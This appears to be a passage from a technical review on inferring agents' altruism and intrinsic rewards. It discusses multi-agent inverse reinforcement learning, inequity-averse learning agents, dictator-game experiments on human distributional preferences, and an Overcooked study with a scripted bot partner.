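This example assumes that the observer knows b. In the full problem, the observer has to infer what B and C want from their behaviour, which may also reflect altruism or spite, so every agent has to appear in at least two groups. Three groups can be enough when there is one more agent than the game has places. For example, three cooks in a two-player game can be observed in all three possible pairs.

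To build up to their theorem, Villin and Dimitrakakis consider an observer who knows every λ. Even then, observing only one group leaves the intrinsic rewards ambiguous up to potential-based shaping, as in single-agent IRL. But the shaping has to match the transitions the agent faces, which depend on its partners. A shaped reward that explains A's behaviour with B will usually predict the wrong behaviour with C. The observer can eliminate rewards that fail in this way.

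The method works only if the two groups differ enough to meet the theorem's rank condition. For each group, the observer calculates how likely each of A's actions is to lead from each state to every other, given how the partners play. These probabilities must differ enough between the groups that changes in how A values future states could not hide the same change in A's intrinsic reward in both, unless that change adds a constant everywhere. Because the condition concerns the partners' behaviour rather than their values, two partners who want different things but act alike count as one.

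The theorem shows that the observer can recover every λ exactly, and every intrinsic reward up to a constant, if every group plays a quantal response equilibrium, the observer knows k, and each agent's two groups meet the rank condition. Not knowing the altruism weights in advance adds no further ambiguity.

To prove this, Villin and Dimitrakakis ask what could hide an error in λ. Suppose the observer wrongly sets A's λ to 1.2. To keep A's behaviour unchanged, d would have to be −0.7 with B but −0.54 with C, so no single change to A's own reward can hide the error. Reducing B's and C's rewards by a sixth would preserve A's behaviour, but those rewards would no longer fit B's and C's behaviour. The remaining option is to change how A values future states, but the rank condition allows only constant changes there.

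The proof rules out each of these three adjustments separately, but it gives no argument for its conclusion that no combination of them works. The theorem also needs the unstated condition that the partners have wants of their own. Suppose neither B nor C has any, but B helps A out of altruism and C obstructs A out of spite. B and C behave very differently, so A's two groups can meet the rank condition. But A's λ is multiplied by zero in both groups, so it cannot be inferred from any amount of data.

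*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* extends its restriction on rewards to zero-sum games with many steps. It first identifies the long-run value of each pair of moves, then works back to the rewards. This method cannot replace regrouping here, because altruism has no separately identifiable effect on play in a zero-sum game.

### Two ways to search for the rewards

The rank condition is hard to check on real data, and an observer can rarely choose who works with whom. Villin and Dimitrakakis therefore use Bayesian inference, which combines the data from all available groups and quantifies the uncertainty in the result. Before seeing any data, the observer treats every λ between −5 and 5 as equally likely and expects intrinsic rewards to be near a neutral value.

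The first method, the direct reward posterior, assumes quantal response equilibrium. It starts with a guess at every agent's intrinsic rewards and λ, draws a value of k, and computes the equilibrium that each group would play. It then calculates how probable the recorded moves are in those equilibria, shifts the guess to make those moves more probable, and adds random noise. After a warm-up period, it keeps the successive guesses, and their spread shows how uncertain the estimates are.

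The second method, the policy-oriented reward posterior, avoids computing equilibria. It first samples policies that could have produced each group's recorded moves, ignoring rewards altogether. Then it guesses the rewards and altruism weights and works out σ_i, the Boltzmann response of each agent i to the others' sampled policies. If every agent's response matches its own sampled policy π_i, the play is stable under those rewards. The mismatch is

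gap = max over i of Σ π_i(a | s)·ln[π_i(a | s)/σ_i(a | s)],

where the sum runs over all states and actions. For example, if an agent chooses one of two actions 80% of the time in some state and the guess predicts 50%, that state adds 0.19 to the agent's sum. The probability of a guess is proportional to its prior probability times exp(−c·gap), where c sets how strictly the observer expects stable play.

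This relaxes the equilibrium assumption, though Villin and Dimitrakakis say it removes it. A gap of zero means the agents are at a quantal response equilibrium, so the method still tends to select rewards that put them close to one. Like Fu and colleagues' approach, it holds the other players at their observed play and solves a simpler problem for each agent. It is also much faster than the direct method, taking about six minutes with four groups in the three-player tests described next, compared with an hour and three quarters.

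### Random games

The main test used randomly generated games with three players, 512 states and five actions. In each of ten runs, Villin and Dimitrakakis created four agents, drew their altruism weights uniformly from −5 to 5, and gave each an intrinsic reward of 1 for a random set of actions in particular states. Each method received 200 recordings of 1,000 steps, either all from one group of three agents or split equally among the four possible groups.

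Villin and Dimitrakakis also tested two earlier methods, multi-agent adversarial IRL and the method from *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (Haynam, Khoja and colleagues, 2025). The latter learns how much each of an agent's actions is worth on average, given the others' policies, and then searches for a reward consistent with those values. Villin and Dimitrakakis added the altruism formula to both methods and supplied the true k, but provided observations of only one group.

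They scaled the errors so that random guessing scores 1. If guessing means drawing λ uniformly from −5 to 5, we can convert the scores into the typical (root-mean-square) errors in λ shown in the last column.

| Method | Groups seen | Altruism error | Typical error in λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-oriented | 4 | 0.024 | 0.6 |
| Policy-oriented | 1 | 0.352 | 2.4 |
| Direct (assumes equilibrium) | 4 | 0.040 | 0.8 |
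| Direct (assumes equilibrium) | 1 | 0.059 | 1.0 |
| Haynam and colleagues | 1 | 0.855 | 3.8 |
| Multi-agent adversarial IRL | 1 | 3.313 | 7.4 |

On this scale, an observer who called every agent selfish would score 0.5, so both earlier methods did worse. An observer who always chose the end of the range with the wrong sign would score 3.5, only slightly worse than multi-agent adversarial IRL. But neither method was designed to separate an agent's own wants from its concern for others. Haynam and colleagues aim to recover each agent's whole reward, and they expect fully cooperative agents to end up with nearly identical rewards.

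Regrouping cut the policy-oriented method's error by a factor of about 15 for altruism and about seven for intrinsic rewards. It made much less difference to the direct method, which reached an error of 0.059 with a single group. This is surprising, because the theory implies that one group should leave the rewards ambiguous. The direct method probably benefited from correctly assuming that the simulated agents played quantal response equilibria and that intrinsic rewards lay between 0 and 1. The second assumption excludes many shaped alternatives.

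That advantage did not carry over to a second set of games, which had four players, 16 states and six agents to choose from. Villin and Dimitrakakis found it extremely difficult to infer either quantity from one group in these games, but using five of the fifteen possible groups helped substantially. The direct method became less accurate with more data, perhaps because equilibria are harder to fit to larger datasets. Adding more groups did not always help, because the total number of recordings was fixed and each group therefore had fewer.

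The policy-oriented method also depends on the noise and on the prior. Villin and Dimitrakakis found it stable for values of k between 0.05 and 0.5, but both methods had trouble when the agents were almost random or, as with the taxi driver, almost perfectly consistent. With an almost flat prior on intrinsic rewards, the estimates of those rewards were no better than random guesses. Estimates of λ were more sensitive to such settings than estimates of intrinsic rewards.

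### A kitchen with mildly spiteful cooks

In a second experiment, Villin and Dimitrakakis tested whether the inferred rewards are useful for building a considerate partner. They simulated a small kitchen based on the video game Overcooked, in which chefs put tomatoes in a pot and deliver the soup. There are three chefs, and two work at a time. Chef 1 wants to deliver soup, chef 3 wants to cook it, and chef 2 wants both. All three have a λ between −0.25 and 0, so they are selfish or slightly spiteful. A spiteful chef can block the pot, for example.

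The observer received 1,000 recordings, either all of chefs 1 and 2 or spread across the three pairs. Villin and Dimitrakakis then replaced chef 1 or chef 2 with a computer-controlled partner. When it replaced chef 1, it maximised

r̂_1 + λ_AI·r̂_2,

where r̂_1 and r̂_2 are the inferred intrinsic rewards and λ_AI is a number they chose, from −8 for a very hostile partner to 8 for a very kind one. The remaining chef selfishly pursued its true intrinsic reward. The table compares these partners with an ideal one built from the true rewards.

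| How the partner was built | Pairs seen | Error in intrinsic rewards | Error in the remaining chef's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-oriented method | 3 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Policy-oriented method | 1 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| Haynam and colleagues' method | 1 | 0.330 | 0.450 |
| Copying the recorded behaviour | 1 | – | 0.548 |

With all three pairs, the partner behaved almost like the ideal partner over the whole range of λ_AI, although none of the recorded chefs had been kind. With Haynam and colleagues' method, raising λ_AI did not help the remaining chef and sometimes left it worse off.

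The cause was a wrong idea of what the chef wanted. The inferred λ isn't used to build the partner, because Villin and Dimitrakakis set λ_AI themselves. Suppose chef 2 stands in front of the pot to annoy chef 1. An observer who misses the spite will conclude that chef 2 likes standing there. A very kind partner built on this conclusion will help chef 2 stand there, when chef 2 wants to cook and deliver soup.

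The kitchen experiment is weaker evidence about measuring altruism. The policy-oriented method had an altruism error of 0.008 with three pairs and 0.076 with one. If random guesses again range from −5 to 5, an error of 0.008 corresponds to about 0.26 in λ, which is as wide as the range of the chefs' true weights. Calling every chef selfish would have given a lower error, about 0.0025. The experiment therefore does not show that the method can tell a selfish chef from a slightly spiteful one. It also leaves out the direct method, which was too slow, so we do not know whether that method would have worked with a single pair here too.

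### When the assumptions fail

All of these agents were simulated and behaved exactly as the direct method assumes. The observer also knew the transitions, meaning how every combination of actions changes the state. This is realistic for a computer game but not for most human settings, and Skalse and Abate proved that errors in the transitions can badly distort the inferred rewards. Virk and colleagues' main proof for zero-sum Markov games also assumes known transitions, but they ran their algorithm with transitions estimated from data as well.

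Villin and Dimitrakakis also assume that every agent knows the others' intrinsic rewards, that each agent has the same λ towards all its partners, that all agents share the same k, and that no agent learns during the recordings. The tomato example shows how wrong the inference can be when one of these assumptions is false. In every row below, passing actually reduces A's own reward by 0.5.

| What is true of A and its partners | A's gain from passing to B and to C | Inferred λ | Inferred d |
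|---|---|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold (λ = 1) | 0.5 and −0.3 | 1 | −0.5 |
| A wrongly thinks C benefits as much as B | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A has λ = 1 towards B and λ = 0 towards C | 0.5 and −0.5 | 1.25 | −0.75 |
| B's k is twice what the observer assumes | 0.5 and −0.3 | 0.44 | −0.39 |
| A is inequality-averse (α = β = 0.5), ahead of B and behind C | 0.25 and −0.85 | 1.4 | −1.1 |

In the second row, A is a full altruist who misjudges C, and the observer wrongly infers that A is selfish and enjoys passing tomatoes. In the third, A cares only about B, but the observer infers that A cares about everyone. In the fourth, B chooses so consistently that its preferences look twice as strong as they are. A then seems to do little for a partner who would gain a great deal, so A's λ looks smaller.

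None of these errors would be visible in the data, because two equations with two unknowns have a solution whatever A does. Observing A with a third partner would expose some of them. Learning is harder to detect, because if A works with B first and C later, anything A learns in between looks like an effect of changing partners. Villin and Dimitrakakis list learning agents, and altruism that depends on the situation or on past behaviour, as future work.

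### Agents built to dislike inequality

The last row of the table shows a different kind of problem, because A cares about equality, which no value of λ can express. A is willing to help B, who has less, but not C, who has more. The observer assumes that A treats both partners alike, so it explains the difference by how much each partner benefits and infers an exaggerated level of altruism and a strong dislike of passing tomatoes.

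To find out whether a method can recover a concern for equality, researchers need agents whose values they already know. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, built such agents by adding the Fehr-Schmidt formula to the rewards of learning programs. In a Markov game the players earn at different moments, so comparing them step by step would make whoever had just been paid look rich. Hughes and colleagues compared running totals instead. With ρ for the rate at which past rewards fade and N for the number of agents, agent j's total at step t is

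e_j(t) = ρ·e_j(t − 1) + r_j(t),

and agent i learns from the reward

u_i = r_i − α/(N − 1)·Σ max(e_j − e_i, 0) − β/(N − 1)·Σ max(e_i − e_j, 0).

Groups of five simulated agents learned to play two games. In Clean Up, agents earn 1 for each apple they eat, but apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a river, which earns nothing. Selfish agents failed to keep the river clean. When all five agents disliked being ahead, two of them cleaned consistently and the group did well. In Harvest, apples grow back only if agents leave enough of them on nearby plants. Agents who disliked being behind helped more in this game, and one in a group of five was enough. That agent fined others who took too much, and each fine reduced its own reward by 1 and the fined agent's by 50.

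An observer using the altruism formula would find it hard to interpret these fines correctly, since they come from a dislike of having less than others. Taken on its own, a fine implies a λ of at most −0.08 in a group of five, which is spite. But the fines also stop the group from stripping the orchard, so an observer who accounts for later harvests might infer that the agent is public-spirited.

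Hughes and colleagues also tested their agents in simpler two-player games modelled on the dictator game. Agents who disliked being ahead often pressed a button that gave their own apples to the other player. Agents who disliked being behind pressed a button that destroyed a richer player's apples, although they gained nothing from it. Selfish agents pressed neither button. An observer could learn more about α and β from these choices than from the larger games, where cooperation also depends on what the agents learn. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties for inequality, the benefits of inequality aversion disappeared.

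Agents in these experiments can see one another's rewards, much as Villin and Dimitrakakis assume. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) removed this information in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*. Each of their agents learns to predict its own reward, then applies the same prediction to what it sees others do to estimate what it would have earned in their place. It uses these estimates in a built-in social preference, either inequality aversion or a simple benevolence similar to a positive λ.

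The results for five agents in Clean Up show that judging agents one at a time can be misleading. In one group, all the agents had the same benevolent preference and could see the true rewards. Together they produced 1,530 apples, but the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest ate nothing. An observer who looked at each agent separately would probably call the cleaners altruists and the eaters selfish. Regrouping the agents could correct this mistake, for example by putting several cleaners together to see whether some start to eat.

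The best inequality-averse group that had to estimate others' rewards produced 1,353 apples, of which the poorest agent got 252, close to the average of 271. Each agent did about a fifth of the cleaning. Inequality-averse agents who saw the true rewards did worse, producing 964 apples, of which the poorest agent got 96. Mohamed and colleagues think this is because an agent that has just eaten seems much better off than one that is cleaning, even though more apples will soon grow for the cleaner. Their more successful agents also estimated what each agent was about to earn, which made the gap seem smaller.

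An experimenter could stop such agents' training, put them in new groups, and check whether an inference method recovers the α and β they were built with. Mohamed and colleagues have two agent designs, and only the one that makes the social preference part of the reward would suit this test. In the other, the preference only changes how strongly the agent learns from each action, so the agent does not maximise any fixed objective and has no true α or β to recover. Villin and Dimitrakakis's method would also be hard to apply to large environments, because it estimates a separate number for every action in every state. Their largest kitchen that fitted in memory had 3,420 states.

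Mohamed and colleagues also ran a version of Clean Up in which two of the five agents valued an apple at 2 instead of 1. The others could not know this and assumed those agents also valued apples at 1. If an agent with λ = 1 makes this mistake, it will do only half as much for its partner as the partner's true reward would justify, and an observer who knows that reward will infer a λ of 0.5.

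## Dividing money when the price of giving varies

Villin and Dimitrakakis change an agent's partners to separate its own wants from its concern for others. Experimental economists usually simplify the problem instead, by giving the partner no choices. In a dictator game, one person divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result, so the chooser doesn't have to fear retaliation or guess what the other person will do. The observer knows the money payoffs, so the only unknown is how the chooser weighs them.

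In the standard version, each dollar given adds one dollar to the other person's payoff. The total is the same however the chooser divides it, so experimenters can't infer from the choice how much the chooser cares about efficiency. They can fix this by varying the value of a gift. Suppose the chooser has 100 tokens, each worth 1 if kept and g if given. The chooser then gives up 1/g for each 1 the other person gains. The table compares an equality-seeker, who wants both payoffs to be the same, with an efficiency-seeker who values both payoffs equally (λ = 1).

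| Worth of a given token (g) | Equality-seeker gives | Payoffs (chooser, other) | Efficiency-seeker gives | Payoffs (chooser, other) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 75, 75 | 100 | 0, 300 |
| 1 | 50 | 50, 50 | Any number | Any split of 100 |
| 1/3 | 75 | 25, 25 | 0 | 100, 0 |

When g is 1, an even split fits both the efficiency-seeker and the person who wants equal payoffs. When g is 1/3, the efficiency-seeker keeps everything, as a selfish person would. Of these three values, only g = 3 separates all three types, and even that is not enough to classify real people, who often fall between types.

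### One number for selfishness and one for the trade-off

The altruism formula and the Fehr-Schmidt formula both struggle with in-between choices. Unless the chooser happens to be indifferent, the first predicts giving all or nothing, and the second predicts giving nothing or equalising exactly. Economists therefore often use a utility function with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), which they also apply to consumers choosing between two goods:

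U = [a·x^ρ + (1 − a)·y^ρ]^(1/ρ).

As before, x is the chooser's payoff and y the other person's. The parameter a, between 0 and 1, measures selfishness, and at a = 1 the other person's payoff does not count. The parameter ρ, which is at most 1, measures the trade-off between efficiency and equality. At ρ = 1 the function is equivalent to the altruism formula with λ = (1 − a)/a, so a = 0.5 describes the efficiency-seeker. U approaches the smaller of the two payoffs as ρ falls towards minus infinity, so the chooser equalises them.

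The utility-maximising share of tokens to give is

G/(G + A), where G = g^(ρ/(1 − ρ)) and A = (a/(1 − a))^(1/(1 − ρ)).

If ρ is positive, G rises with g, so the chooser gives more tokens when they are worth more to the other person. If ρ is negative, the chooser gives fewer tokens as g rises, because fewer are needed to equalize the two payoffs. With a = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, the chooser gives 75 of 100 tokens at g = 3 and 25 at g = 1/3. With the same a and ρ = −1, the chooser gives 37 at g = 3 and 63 at g = 1/3.

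Choices at a single price cannot identify both a and ρ. For example, giving 30 tokens at g = 1 fits both a = 0.60 with ρ = 0.5 and a = 0.84 with ρ = −1. At g = 3, someone with the first pair of values would give 56 tokens, while someone with the second would give 20. A completely selfish person gives nothing at any price, so their choices provide no information about ρ.

### Checking that the choices fit together

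Before estimating a and ρ, an economist can check whether any utility function could have produced a person's choices. If someone chose division X when they could afford Y, they revealed that they like X at least as much as Y. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if a chain of such choices implies that X is at least as good as Y, the person never chooses Y when X would have left tokens to spare.

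Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, applied this test to 176 economics students. Two of their budgets show how someone could fail it. Both have 40 tokens, but in the first a token is worth 3 points if kept and 1 if given, and the second reverses these values. Suppose someone gives 36 tokens in the first, for payoffs of 12 to themselves and 36 to the other person, and 4 tokens in the second, for payoffs of 36 and 12. Either division would have taken only 24 tokens under the other budget, so each time this person passed up the division they chose the other time, though it would have left 16 tokens to spare. No utility function that rises with both payoffs can explain this. Researchers commonly measure how serious such a contradiction is by how far the budgets would have to shrink to remove it. Here they would have to shrink to 60% of their size, far below the 95% that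 Andreoni and Miller accepted as close enough to consistent.

Each student faced eight or eleven budgets, knowing that the experimenters would pay out one of their choices with a randomly chosen recipient. Only three students fell below the 95% threshold. The test was reasonably demanding, since 78% of simulated students who chose at random violated the axiom with eight budgets and 95% did with eleven. Selfish people pass automatically because they always keep everything, but when Andreoni and Miller built artificial students by mixing real students' choices, 76% failed with eight budgets and 86% with eleven. Most students therefore followed some stable rule within the session, though the test cannot show whether they would follow it elsewhere.

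Three simple rules exactly described the choices of 43% of the students. Andreoni and Miller assigned each of the remaining students to the closest rule and fitted the CES function to each of these three groups. Their estimates imply that the groups would give the following numbers of tokens in the 100-token example.

| Type | Share of students | g = 3 | g = 1 | g = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly selfish | 23% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
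| Closest to selfish (a = 0.76, ρ = 0.62) | 24% | 23 | 5 | 1 |
| Exactly equalising | 14% | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Closest to equalising (a = 0.65, ρ = −0.35) | 16% | 32 | 38 | 45 |
| Exactly efficient | 6% | 100 | Any number | 0 |
| Closest to efficient (a = 0.58, ρ = 0.67) | 16% | 78 | 28 | 4 |

At g = 3, a mostly selfish student gives 23 tokens and a strict equaliser gives 25, so an observer who saw only this price could easily confuse them. At g = 1/3, the mostly selfish student gives 1 token and the equaliser gives 75.

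### Equality or help for the worst-off

The equalisers may care about raising the smallest payoff, which economists call a maximin preference, rather than about equality itself. With two people and a fixed budget of tokens, equal payoffs also make the smaller payoff as large as possible, and the CES function cannot distinguish the two preferences. An observer can separate them by offering choices in which helping one person hurts the other little or not at all.

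Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, ran 29 small games with 467 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley. In one game, the chooser picked between 400 for each person and 375 for themselves with 750 for a passive partner. About half (48% in Barcelona and 50% in Berkeley) chose the second option. They gave up 25 and ended up with 375 less than their partner, which Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts no one would do. Under the altruism formula, this choice requires a λ of only about 0.07.

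Charness and Rabin compared several theories across their seven two-person dictator games. Their theory of social-welfare preferences assumes that people want to raise everyone's payoff but care more about whoever has less. It was consistent with 97% of choices, compared with 75% for inequality aversion and 68% for selfishness, partly because it often permits both options. Counting only the choices where a theory permits just one option, its predictions were correct 87% of the time, compared with 64% for selfishness and 46% for inequality aversion. When they fitted a single noisy chooser to the responders' decisions in all their two-person games, the estimates corresponded to a λ of about 0.74 towards someone with less and 0.02 towards someone with more.

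In *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, Engelmann and Strobel (2004) used three-person games to separate the motives further. In one game, the chooser always received 12 German marks and decided what two poorer people would get. Of 30 participants, 53% gave them 5 and 4 marks, and 27% gave them 11 and 2, which has the larger total. The Fehr-Schmidt formula predicts the 11 and 2 split because it leaves the chooser less far ahead on average. Concern for the poorest person explains the majority's choice better.

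People were also willing to pay for outcomes that raised both the total and the smallest payoff. In another game, participants could take 9 marks and leave the other two players 10 and 1, or take 7 and leave them 16 and 5. The second option cost participants 22% of their own payoff and put them further behind the richest person, but 77% chose it.

Engelmann and Strobel's cleanest test of efficiency against equality was a game in which the chooser always received 4 marks, the lowest payoff, so maximin preferences could not affect the choice. The chooser could give the other two players 14 and 5, 11 and 6, or 8 and 7. Most chose 14 and 5, the largest total, but all the participants were attending introductory economics lectures. Fehr, Naef and Schmidt repeated the game with other groups in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences* (2005).

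| Participants | Number | Chose 14 and 5 | Chose 11 and 6 | Chose 8 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics students, Berlin (original) | 30 | 60% | 7% | 33% |
| Economics students, Munich | 109 | 58% | 15% | 28% |
| Other students, Munich | 83 | 25% | 20% | 54% |
| Economics students, Zurich | 58 | 53% | 16% | 31% |
| Other students and bank employees, Zurich | 162 | 33% | 15% | 52% |

The gap between economists and everyone else is large and appeared in both cities. It could come from what economics students learn or from who decides to study economics. The choice of 8 and 7 is ambiguous because it reduces inequality but also suits a spiteful person who wants the others to have as little as possible. Charness and Rabin describe a related experiment by Charness and Grosskopf in which people received 600 whatever they chose for the other person. In one choice, 33% gave the other person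 600 rather than 900. In another, 11% gave 400 rather than 600, which only a wish to be ahead explains. By this measure, about a third of the apparent equalisers were competitive.

The two teams also disagreed about statistics. Engelmann and Strobel pooled their data and found that neither of the Fehr-Schmidt terms added anything once they accounted for the total and the smallest payoff. But the variables overlap. In a group of three,

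total payoff = 3 × own payoff + (amounts by which others are ahead) − (amounts by which others are behind).

The effects of all four quantities can't be estimated together, so an analyst has to leave one out. Engelmann and Strobel left out the chooser's own payoff in one analysis and merged the two Fehr-Schmidt terms in another. Fehr and colleagues report that if the term for being ahead is left out instead, the effect of efficiency becomes statistically insignificant. The regressions are therefore weak evidence, and the direct comparisons of choices are better. Those comparisons suggest that efficiency, equality and concern for the poorest each matter to substantial numbers of people, in proportions that depend on whom the researchers recruit.

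### Larger samples and repeated measurements

Eight or eleven choices are too few to estimate a and ρ precisely for one person. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2007), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, used a graphical computer interface to collect many more choices from each participant. They also added three-person budgets, in which the chooser decides how much to keep and how to divide the rest between two others. The division between the two others shows how the chooser weighs efficiency against equality, separately from self-interest.

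In 2015 the same three researchers and the economist Pamela Jakiela published *The Distributional Preferences of an Elite*, which applied this approach to students likely to become influential. Boston University's *Why Money Flows Uphill* explains the motivation with the economist Arthur Okun's image of a leaky bucket, in which some money is usually lost when it is moved from rich to poor. According to the article, Yale law students favoured efficiency over equality by about four to one and Berkeley undergraduates by about three to two, while American adults were split about evenly. An observer who used the Yale students to estimate Americans' values would greatly overestimate how many favour efficiency.

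The figure for American adults comes from *The Distributional Preferences of Americans*, in which Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv studied a large and diverse survey panel. They estimated a separate CES function for each person and found that roughly as many people had preferences focused on equality as on efficiency. Most people's choices were again broadly consistent with maximising some utility function.

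These preferences also seem to last. In *The distributional preferences of Americans, 2013–2016*, Fisman, Jakiela and colleagues (2023) measured the same people twice and found that their preferences in 2013 strongly predicted those in 2016. People whose household income rose became more self-interested, and those who voted for the Democratic presidential candidate in both 2012 and 2016 became more focused on equality. An estimate of someone's values can therefore remain useful for years, but it may go out of date if their circumstances change.

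Other researchers have looked for a small number of types of people. *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences* (2023) found the same three types in all four of its data sets: inequality-averse, altruistic and mostly selfish. The method did not fix the number of types in advance, and the types were very stable over time. A person's type alone predicted new choices as well as a model with separate parameters for each person, and better than a model that treated everyone as the same.

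*The Many Faces of Human Sociality* also found three stable types, but different ones. Two are altruistic to different degrees, and the third resents having less than others but is otherwise selfish. No type is purely selfish, and none dislikes being ahead. In both works, a few types capture most of the useful variation, but what those types are seems to depend on the games, the formula and the people studied.

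### Whether giving in the laboratory reveals values

Economists have long doubted that dictator games measure what people value. In *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?* (2007), Levitt and List argued that participants behave more generously partly because they know someone is studying them. If so, even though the other player makes no decisions, the chooser still has an audience and may be giving money to win its approval.

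Some evidence supports this. Andreoni and Miller's students gave away 23% of the money when a token was worth the same whether kept or given away. Andreoni and Miller mention two earlier double-blind experiments, in which even the experimenters did not know who gave what. Average giving in those was 9% and 15%. At ρ = 0, a is the share of the money that a person keeps, so a drop from 23% to 9% would raise it from 0.77 to 0.91. Because these were different experiments, some of the gap may have other causes. The comparison also covers only one price, so it cannot show whether being watched changes how people respond to the price (ρ) or only makes them give more.

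A second objection is that how much people give depends on what else they could do. List reported in 2007 that far fewer people gave anything when they could also take money from the other person. This is hard to reconcile with any fixed CES function. Under such a function, someone whose favourite division is to give $2 out of $10 would like giving nothing less, and taking money less still, so the new option should matter only to people who were giving nothing. If givers stop giving, they are probably responding to what the options suggest about acceptable behaviour, since giving nothing looks less mean when one could have taken money. Andreoni and Miller's consistency test would not detect this, because all their budgets for sharing tokens ran from keeping everything to giving everything.

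Playing another game first can change the apparent balance between efficiency and equality in people's choices, even when the payoffs stay the same. Fehr and colleagues had some economics students play an ultimatum game before choosing among Engelmann and Strobel's three-person divisions. Afterwards, the share choosing the largest total fell by 15 percentage points in the game where the chooser is always poorest, and by 25 points in a similar game where the chooser is in the middle. Fehr and colleagues suggest that bargaining made the students see one another as opponents.

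The main reply to these objections is that the estimates predict choices in other games. Andreoni and Miller used their six types to predict cooperation in an earlier prisoner's dilemma experiment, in which participants met random partners over 200 rounds. They predicted a cooperation rate between 6% and 22%, depending on what the roughly efficient students would do when indifferent, and the actual rate was 20%. The three types in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality* also improved predictions of individuals' behavior in additional games. But all of these games were experiments, where the same audience may have been present.

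Voting provides a better test because a vote is secret and has no obvious connection to dividing tokens, so a wish to impress the experimenter is unlikely to explain a link between the two. Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv (2017), in *Distributional preferences and political behavior*, found that Americans who favoured equality over efficiency were more likely than others to have voted for Barack Obama in 2012 and to be Democrats. In Zurich, however, Fehr and colleagues found no relationship between participants' choices and their position on a left-right scale. They had only two choices from each participant, which may have been too few to detect a modest relationship, or political divisions in Switzerland may be about different issues.

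The voting result supports ρ more than a. It suggests that people who favour equality in the laboratory also favour it outside, but it does not show that someone who gives away a quarter of an experimenter's money would give away a quarter of their own. Dictator games look fairly reliable for ranking people by their concern for equality, but less so for estimating how generous they are in absolute terms.

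### What a passive partner hides

A passive partner has done nothing to deserve kindness or punishment. To measure how much this matters, Charness and Rabin gave responders the same choice after different moves by the other person, A. Responders again chose between 400 for each person and a split of 375 for themselves and 750 for A.

| What happened before the choice | Responders who helped A |
|---|---|
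| Nothing (A is passive) | 48% and 50% |
| A gave up a payoff of 725 to 800 that left the responder with nothing | 38% to 39% |
| A gave up 550 for each person | 7% and 18% |

In the last row, A had rejected a fair and generous division for a chance at more, and most responders did not help. An observer who had measured their values in games with a passive partner would have expected about half of them to help. After a generous move by A, responders were no more helpful than with a passive partner, and possibly less. Reciprocity in these games mostly meant withdrawing kindness from people who behaved selfishly. In Charness and Rabin's fitted model, A's misbehaviour lowers the responder's λ from 0.74 to 0.46 when the responder is ahead, and from 0.02 to −0.08 when the responder is behind.

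The Barcelona students were mostly studying economics or business, while the Berkeley students came from a wider range of subjects. The two groups helped a passive partner equally often, although the results from Munich and Zurich would suggest a difference. But this choice may not separate economists from others as sharply as the three-person games do, because one option gives both players exactly 400 and taking 375 instead is a small sacrifice.

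People also show surprisingly little dislike of being behind when their partner is passive. In Charness and Rabin's experiments, none of 36 people turned down 200 for themselves and 800 for a passive partner when the alternative was nothing for either. When the partner had given up an equal split to leave the responder with this choice, 9% to 12% turned it down.

Andreoni and Miller tested the same motive by letting 34 students destroy money. In one case the student had 10 points and the other person 130, and the student chose what each point would be worth, from 0 to 10 cents. At v cents per point, the Fehr-Schmidt value of the outcome is

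10v − α·120v = v·(10 − 120α),

so anyone with an α above 1/12 should set the value to zero. In fact, 27 of the 34 chose the full 10 cents and only one chose zero. Yet under the same formula, refusing $2 out of $10 in an ultimatum game requires an α above 1/3. Many refusals there are probably retaliation for a mean offer, and an observer who explains them by α alone will overestimate how much people dislike having less.

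The dictator games also don't measure what people believe about one another. To predict behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma, Andreoni and Miller needed to know how likely a player was to meet a cooperator, and they could not learn this from the dictator games. Two equality-seekers with the same α and β would divide tokens identically, but one might cooperate with a stranger and the other defect because they have different expectations of strangers.

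## Helping a scripted partner in a cooking game

A scripted, computer-controlled partner is a compromise between the recipient in a dictator game, who cannot act at all, and a real opponent, because it can move around and ask for help but does not learn. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) paired 300 American adults (190 white and 110 Latino) with such a partner in an online game where helping takes up the player's time. They then applied single-agent IRL to the recordings to see whether an artificial agent could learn each group's typical level of altruism by observation.

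### The kitchen and the script

The game is a simplified version of Overcooked, like the simulated kitchen with spiteful chefs. Two chefs work in separate halves of a kitchen for 60 seconds. Each puts three onions in a pot, fetches a bowl and delivers the soup for 10 points. The chefs have separate scores, and both scores appear on the screen. The chef on the left has onions close by, while the chef on the right has a long walk to get them. The left-hand chef can save the other chef this walk by leaving an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the two halves, but then has less time to cook.

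Participants played on the left in the first and third rounds and on the right in the second. They did not know that the other chef was a bot. When the bot was on the right, it called for help every time it passed the bridge empty-handed. When it was on the left, it gave onions to a random half of the participants and none to the rest.

Oliveira and colleagues trained their agents only on the first round, in which the bot followed the same program for everyone. They don't mention the bot learning, so an observer can treat it as part of the environment, like the tit-for-tat player earlier. This makes single-agent IRL a reasonable choice.

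Scripting the partner's behavior does not control what participants expected. Someone who thought they were playing with a person and expected to change places later might have shared onions in the hope of getting some back. Oliveira and colleagues did not ask participants what they believed about their partner.

### What the algorithm learned

Oliveira and colleagues cut the first-round recordings into 2,958 short stretches. Each began when a participant picked up an onion and ended when they put it in their own pot or on the bridge. In 476 of them (16%), the participant shared the onion.

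The reward function was a small neural network with 18 inputs. Fourteen described the chef's position, direction and progress towards the stove. The other four recorded whether an onion was on the bridge, whether the pot contained onions, and whether each chef was holding an onion.

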